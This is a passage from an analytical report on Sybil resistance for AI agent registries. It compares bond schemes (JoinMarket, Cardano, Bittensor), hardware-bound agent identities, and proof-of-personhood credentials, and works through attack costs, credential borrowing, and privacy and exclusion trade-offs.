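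Squaring the amount locked penalises splitting it. Suppose a maker locks 100 bitcoins, either in one bond or in ten bonds of 10 for the same period. Leaving out the interest factor, which is the same for every bond, the single bond has a weight of 100², or 10,000. Each smaller bond has a weight of 10², or 100, so the ten together have a weight of 1,000.

The software doesn't have to use a square. JoinMarket NG's *jmcore.bond_calc* gives a default exponent of 1.3, which weakens the penalty considerably.

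| Exponent | One bond of 100 bitcoins | Ten bonds of 10 | Weight kept after splitting | Bitcoins needed to restore the original weight with ten bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 percent | 316 |
| 1.3 | 398 | 200 | 50 percent | 170 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 percent | 100 |

With the square, Belcher estimated that an attacker would have to lock 30,000 to 80,000 bitcoins for six months, or burn 45 to 120, to have a good chance of filling every place in everyone's transactions. The attacker gets locked coins back, so the much smaller figures for burning are a better guide to the cost of an attack. The two ranges imply an interest rate of about 0.3 percent a year. An attacker who could earn 5 percent elsewhere would give up about 760 bitcoins by locking 30,000 for six months. Long-term holders would give up almost nothing, but the Bitcoin Wiki's *Fidelity bonds* page says they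 presumably wouldn't want to undermine Bitcoin's privacy.

These estimates predate the use of the bonds, and they depend on how much honest makers lock. If every honest maker locked half as much, the attacker would need to lock only half as much. The estimates also assume an exponent of 2, so they don't apply to software that uses 1.3.

How strongly the penalty deters someone also depends on their motive. In Belcher's example, a maker who splits a bond into five earns a fifth of the fees that the undivided bond would have earned, so a maker who wants fees has a good reason to keep the coins together. But Dmitry Petukhov replied to Belcher that an attacker also gains from identifying users. Someone paid to trace a payment may not care about losing four fifths of the fees.

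JoinMarket now uses time-locked bonds, according to the Bitcoin Wiki, but their use alone doesn't establish that they have kept attackers away. An operator who fills every place in a transaction has good reason not to reveal it, and the ledger doesn't show who owns the makers' coins, so even a complete count of bonds wouldn't show how many attacks had succeeded.

### Cardano's pledge

Cardano lets owners assign their stake to a pool, whose operator runs the server and shares the rewards. An operator can therefore control far more stake than it owns, and can open several pools under different names. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward rule meant to produce many pools of equal size and make this kind of Sybil attack expensive.

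Paying each pool in proportion to its stake fails to keep members spread across many pools. Every pool has a fixed running cost, so members keep more of the reward in a larger pool. In simulations with 100 stakeholders, everyone ended up in a single pool after about 100 rounds.

Their solution is to stop increasing a pool's reward once it holds 1/k of all stake, where k is the desired number of pools. But an operator with a full pool can get around the cap by opening another one. The rule therefore also rewards the operator's own stake in the pool, called the pledge. A full pool receives

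R/(1 + α) × (1/k + α·λ)

where R is the total reward, λ is the pledge as a share of all stake, and α sets how much the pledge counts.

Suppose k is 100, α is 0.5 and the total reward is 1 million coins. An operator who pledges 1 percent of all stake to one pool fills it alone, and the pool receives 10,000 coins. If the operator instead opens ten pools with a pledge of 0.1 percent each and other owners fill them, each pool receives 7,000. The pledge accounts for 3,333 coins in total in both cases, so splitting doesn't reduce the total bonus. But each of the ten pools has less to share with members, which makes it less attractive than a rival with a larger pledge.

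Brünjes and colleagues prove a lower bound on the stake that an operator needs to run t full pools at equilibrium:

t × (s − (c_max − c/t)/R × (1 + 1/α))

Here s is the stake of the strongest rival the operator has to keep out, c_max is the highest running cost among the other stakeholders, and c is the cost of the operator's server. For every pool it opens, the operator needs nearly as much stake as that rival. It needs less than the full amount because one server can run all t pools.

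The discount grows as α shrinks. In an example where an operator seeks five of ten pools, a rival holds 2 percent of all stake, and running costs are 0.1 percent of the total reward, the operator needs at least 8.8 percent of all stake when α is 0.5. That minimum falls to 5.6 percent when α is 0.1, and the bound gives no protection when α is below about 0.04.

Even the stronger figure is low compared with ordinary proof of stake. In one of the paper's examples, also with ten pools, an attacker who isn't interested in profit needs at least 9.89 percent of all stake to control half of the pools, because members who delegate to those pools supply the rest of their stake. Without delegation, the attacker would need half of all stake to control half of the stake-weighted votes.

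The bound grows in proportion to the number of pools, and Brünjes and colleagues consider this the best achievable when owners are anonymous. A flat bond scales the same way. However, a registry sets the bond amount in advance, while the pledge an operator needs depends on its rivals. Holding a pledge may also cost less than holding a bond, because the pledged stake still earns rewards.

The network tested the reward rule with k set to 100 and α set to zero before using it on its main ledger. More than 900 pools appeared, and the first 100 held about 70 percent of the stake, which the paper presents as consistent with its theory. Because α was zero, pledges had no effect on rewards, so the test provides no evidence about whether pledges deter operators from running several pools. The 900 pools could also have had far fewer than 900 operators.

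### When money counts more than once

The networks differ in what happens to the money and in what an operator loses by splitting it.

| Rule | Cost of an idle identity | Effect of splitting the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable flat bond | forgone interest | one full place for each bond |
| Bittensor's burn | the whole fee, and another after each eviction | one place for each fee paid |
| Bittensor's bond | the burned part, plus locked money that only earnings release | one place for each entry price paid |
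| JoinMarket's squared bond | forgone interest | ten equal bonds keep a tenth of the weight |
| Cardano's pledge | running a server, if the pledged stake still earns rewards | the same total bonus, but less attractive pools |

Among these rules, only JoinMarket's reduces an operator's total weight when they split a fixed amount of money across identities. Each additional coin in a bond adds more weight than the last, which also favours rich makers. If weight grows with the square of the amount locked, someone who locks 100 bitcoins gets 10,000 times the weight of someone who locks one for the same period. If fees are proportional to weight, the richer maker earns 100 times as much per bitcoin. An exponent of 1.3 reduces that advantage to about four times, but also weakens the penalty for splitting.

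As a partial remedy, Belcher suggested that takers choose about one in eight makers without regard to bonds, so that people with few coins could still take part. An attacker can fill those places with fake identities, so they add little protection.

Cardano faces the same trade-off. If α is zero, the operators with the lowest costs run the pools at equilibrium. As α grows, the advantage shifts towards operators with the most stake. A large minimum bond has a similar effect. Brünjes and colleagues mention an early plan for Ethereum that required 1,500 ether, then worth more than $370,000. They warn that such a minimum would exclude many people, while a much lower one might let a small amount of stake control the system.

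A penalty for splitting also applies equally to one operator with ten bonds and ten people with one bond each. If each bond is 10 bitcoins, the operator and the ten people have the same total weight, so the Sybil cost is still zero by Kwon and colleagues' definition. The operator has less weight than it could have had under a single identity, but a single identity can't fill ten places.

A registry might pick translation agents at random, with each agent's chance proportional to the square of its bond. If twenty honest translators have locked $100 each and an operator adds eighteen fakes at $100 each, the operator has a 47 percent chance of being picked, the same as if chances were proportional to the bond itself. If one honest translator then raises its bond to $2,000, the operator's chance falls to 4 percent. But that translator now has a 92 percent chance, and the other nineteen honest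 translators share the remaining 4 percent.

If the registry sorts agents by bond alone, squaring the bonds doesn't change the order. The operator could then take the first eighteen places by locking $101 for each fake, or $1,818 in all, as long as no honest translator locked more than $100.

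## Design proposals: identities tied to persons, companies or devices

A payment rule can't distinguish one operator with ten bonds from ten people with one bond each. The alternative is to tie each identity to something harder to multiply than money, such as a security chip, a company or a human body. Most of these proposals rely on reasoning about the design. Their figures mostly count early users or measure speed, which reveals little about how a determined operator would respond.

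### One chip, one identity

Drake (2026) proposes registering agents by their hardware in *Agent Identity Registry System*. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that the manufacturer certifies and software can't copy. To register, an agent sends the chip's certificate to a registrar, a company that enrols agents much as other companies sell domain names. The registrar checks that a recognised manufacturer signed the certificate and that the chip doesn't already back another identity. It then sends an encrypted challenge that only that chip can answer.

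Agents without such a chip can still register, but at a lower trust tier.

| Tier | What holds the key | What one more identity requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | a security chip in a computer | another chip |
| Portable | a smart card or USB security key | another card or key |
| Enclave | a protected part of a processor, as in Apple's devices | another device, though the proof is weaker for some makers |
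| Virtual | a chip simulated by the software that runs virtual machines | another virtual machine |
| Declared | ordinary software | a new key, within a rate limit |

Drake argues that N identities need N devices, which would make large-scale fraud "economically infeasible". Once a device backs an identity, it can never back another in the same namespace (Drake's term for a separate list of identities), even after the agent retires. If the device is a $30 USB security key, the $30 works like a registration fee and equals six years' interest on a $100 bond at 5 percent. Ten thousand identities would cost $300,000, compared with about $4,110 in lost interest to hold 10,000 such bonds for 30 days.

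Smaller attacks remain affordable. Keys for eighteen fake translation agents cost $540, which an operator can recover in eleven months if the agents bring in an extra $50 a month in profit. A cheat who takes $40 from a client can buy a new $30 key and return with a clean record. Maleki and colleagues rate device-bound work highly because it requires new spending in every period, but an operator pays for each key only once.

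The permanent binding also affects honest people. Someone who buys a second-hand computer can't register an agent with its chip if the previous owner already did.

### Rented, virtual and hijacked chips

Whoever runs the software behind virtual machines can create as many simulated chips as they like. Drake acknowledges that the virtual tier gives no protection against such an operator, and requires registrars to label these chips. The label is easy to get wrong. For example, the draft's list of test identities wrongly puts a virtual chip from VMware in the sovereign tier.

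The declared tier relies on rate limits. Drake suggests starting at 20 registrations an hour from one internet address, which would still allow 14,400 in 30 days.

An operator can also rent a physical server and use its chip. Drake recommends that login tokens for hardware-backed agents last five minutes or less. The chip must then sign again, so the operator has to keep paying rent or move the identity to a device it owns. Hijacked computers are cheaper than rented ones. Malware that can make a computer's chip sign could register that computer as an agent, and the draft relies on other defences to stop such malware. Laurie and Clayton's spammers with a million hijacked machines would have had up to a million chips.

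One chip can also back an identity in each of several namespaces. Anyone who owns an internet domain may run a namespace, and the shared global namespace can't open until someone sets up a governing authority. Until then, a registry that accepts agents from ten namespaces may admit ten identities backed by the same chip. The namespaces could catch this by comparing chip fingerprints, but services that rely on the namespaces normally don't see the fingerprints.

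A registry therefore has to trust the chip makers and the registrars, since a dishonest registrar could issue many identities for one chip in its own namespace. It would also have to trust the global authority, which decides whose chips count. Drake concedes that if someone captured this authority, the whole shared namespace would suffer.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The status page for Drake's April version shows no publication stream, and the May version expired on 24 November 2026. The May version reports just over 20 test identities at 1id.com, Drake's own registrar. The two services it lists as accepting them belong to the same company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists agent identity standards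 among the infrastructure still missing.

### A verified person or company behind each agent

A chip identifies a machine but not its owner. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a person or organisation must answer for every agent, because an AI system has no legal standing and the law attributes its actions to whoever it works for.

In this design, an approved institution checks the user's identity and issues a signed credential. The user can then prove facts on the ledger, such as being over 18 and not under sanctions, without revealing a name. The proof creates a user contract. Each of the user's agents gets its own contract that points to the user's, so anyone can see which agents belong to the same user.

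An operator can add another agent for only the cost of gas, but needs another user contract to make that agent look independent. The price of a user contract depends on what the institutions require. Proof that someone is over 18 doesn't rule out an earlier registration by the same person, so the institutions would also have to check for duplicates. If they accept companies, an operator could form eighteen of them wherever that is cheapest.

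Lin and colleagues also identify each agent by a fingerprint of its program and require it to prove that it is running that program. This prevents an operator from secretly swapping the program, but the operator can still register many near-copies, because changing a single character produces a new fingerprint.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also binds each agent to a human, and proves a theorem about Sybil resistance under stated assumptions. But it relies on existing systems, such as the technology behind "log in with" buttons, to identify the human. An operator who can open a second account with such a system can pose as a second human.

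### Counting people instead of agents

Proof of personhood aims to give each human one root credential. It can't do the same for agents, because a program has no body to count and anyone can copy it in seconds. Two copies of a translation agent, for example, might belong to one business or to two.

DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes a version that she and other researchers proposed in 2024. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the person appears under a different pseudonym at each service. A registry would see the same pseudonym whenever that person added an agent, so it could count the person's agents without learning who the person is. It could also recognise a cheat who came back with a new agent. Friedman and Resnick's certified names work much the same way.

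Issuers check that someone is a new person by looking at government documents or biometrics, or by asking other people to vouch for them, as in a trust network. The company World scans a person's iris, turns the scan into a code and checks that the code isn't already on its list.

One person may legitimately run many agents, such as a translator, a shopping assistant and a calendar assistant. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that people should explicitly delegate authority to agents and that the agents should be identifiable as AI. A registry that follows this approach can limit the total listings, votes or free samples that one person's agents receive, rather than the number of agents.

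### Schemes that link agents to a verified human

In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which links agents to its iris-based credential. World then reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). Most of these people may never link an agent.

Exa, a search service, gives each verified person 100 free requests a month for each of two functions, according to its *World AgentKit* documentation. Exa charges for further requests. All of a person's agents share the allowance, so a thousand agents with one owner get no more free requests than a single agent does. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, also accepts AgentKit and requires an iris scan before someone can link an agent.

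World also tested the link by offering 500 hats that people's agents could order, with a limit of one per verified person. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that buyers in four countries claimed them all and that creating extra agents gave nobody extra eligibility. This shows that the limit worked, but it is weak evidence that it would stop organised fraud, because a hat gives people little reason to borrow a stranger's credential. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World extended its tools to banks in October.

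Celo's *Self Agent ID* documentation describes an ERC-8004 registry that ties each agent to a passport or identity card. The owner scans the document with a phone, which then produces a proof that a unique human is behind the agent. No personal data is sent out. Sample code in Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID* guide sets a "sybilLimit" of three, apparently the most agents a service will accept from one person. Use seems to have started slowly. According to an undated note in Self Protocol's code, the main network had about 22 registrations with a human proof.

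Concordium runs another registry in which every agent traces back to a verified human. It lists a fee of 3 euro cents, which is currently waived. A registry that has verified the owner has less need for a high price on each agent.

### A bond that rises with each identity

A registry that can count a person's agents can charge more for each additional one. Suppose the bond is $100 for the first agent, $200 for the second, $300 for the third and so on. Someone with n agents then has to lock

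100 × n × (n + 1) / 2 dollars

An honest translator with one agent still locks $100. The operator with eighteen fakes has to lock $17,100 instead of $1,800. At 5 percent a year, the operator's interest cost over 30 days rises from $7.40 to $70.27, which is more than the $50 the operator hoped to gain. A flat bond would have to be about $676 per agent, for honest translators too, to push that cost above $50.

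The Sybil cost, as Kwon and colleagues define it, is now positive, because eighteen people with one agent each lock only $1,800 in total. But the scheme relies on a trusted third party to issue the credentials.

The link also makes slashing more effective. If one of the eighteen agents provably steals, the contract can take all $17,100 instead of one $100 bond. A wrong verdict would cost an honest owner just as much.

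Honest operators with large fleets would have the most trouble with a rising bond. Olas, which openly keeps 605 identities in one contract, would have to lock $18.3 million. A registry could let such an operator list a whole fleet as one entry with one bond, and apply the rising bond only to agents that compete as separate entries. It could also cap the number of entries per person. A cap of three would stop a developer from listing a fourth useful agent, while the rising bond would let the developer list all four by locking $1,000.

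A rising bond still lets rich operators buy more listings. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that payment alone can't fairly allocate scarce goods such as tickets, because agents that can pay will take them all. An operator who could make $1,000 a month from eighteen listings would accept losing $70.27 in interest.

### Borrowed credentials

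People can sell or lend their credentials. DiResta expects a market in "mule" accounts, whose owners rent out access. This would probably be easy with AgentKit, since, according to Exa's instructions, the owner approves an agent's wallet once and the agent then signs for itself. In Lin and colleagues' design, the agent checks its owner's biometrics before starting, so a lender would have to be available more often.

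The table shows how borrowing affects the rising bond for an operator that wants eighteen agents, has one credential of its own and expects to gain $50 over 30 days.

| Credentials used | Agents on each | Total bonds | Interest over 30 days | Break-even rent per borrowed credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | $17,100 | $70.27 | none borrowed; the attack loses money |
| 2 | 9 | $9,000 | $36.99 | $13.01 |
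| 3 | 6 | $6,300 | $25.89 | $12.05 |
| 6 | 3 | $3,600 | $14.79 | $7.04 |
| 18 | 1 | $1,800 | $7.40 | $2.51 |

If the operator can borrow even one credential for less than $13 a month, the attack is profitable again. With eighteen credentials, a steeper price schedule makes no difference, because each agent counts as the first one registered to a different person. Deterrence then depends on what people charge to lend a credential. World attracted some of its early users, including people in developing countries, by offering them a cryptocurrency token, so an operator might recruit lenders similarly.

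The issuer may also fail to check that its IDs belong to humans. According to DiResta, the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the network had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human. An operator might not need to borrow a real person's identity to get an ID from such an issuer.

### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeeping

Critics worry that these schemes will let companies and governments track people, and a person can't change their fingerprints if the data leaks. Designers reply that the credential can prove a single fact and that each service can be given a different pseudonym. But to count a person's agents, a registry has to link them to each other. AgentKit records the link on a public ledger, where a service can look up an agent's wallet and find an anonymous number for its owner. If other services get the same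 number, they can also link that person's agents.

Drake rejects most of the privacy objection for machines, arguing that the reasons for protecting human pseudonyms don't apply to them. This argument is less convincing for a personal assistant, whose purchases and messages reveal a lot about its owner. Drake does let an agent prove its tier without revealing its identity, but a service that accepts only this proof can't tell whether a hundred requests come from one agent or a hundred.

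The same systems can shut out people who have no passport or no readable fingerprints. DiResta cites reports that failed checks in India's Aadhaar identity system kept people from food rations and welfare payments they were entitled to. The proposed remedy is to accept several kinds of proof from several issuers. But the limit is one credential per person *per issuer*, so accepting more issuers lets one person hold more credentials. If a registry accepted five issuers, the operator could spread eighteen agents over five credentials of its own. The rising bonds would then total $4,200 and cost $17.26 a month in interest, so the attack would be profitable without any borrowing.

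Whoever issues the credentials becomes a gatekeeper, which is what people who build open registries wanted to avoid. DiResta warns that a few issuers could control access to economic and civic life, and that identity systems tend to spread beyond their original purpose, as the US Social Security number did. DiResta proposes requiring strong proof only where the stakes are high and leaving much of the internet open to unverified users. Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey that DiResta helped conduct, more than 75 percent of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25 percent said they would use them for social media.

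A registry could also make the credential optional. People who showed one would lock $100 for their first agent, and everyone else would lock $676 for each agent. Eighteen anonymous fakes would then cost about as much in interest as they earned. An honest newcomer who didn't want to scan a passport or an iris would give up $2.78 a month in interest instead of 41 cents, and would need $676 to lock.
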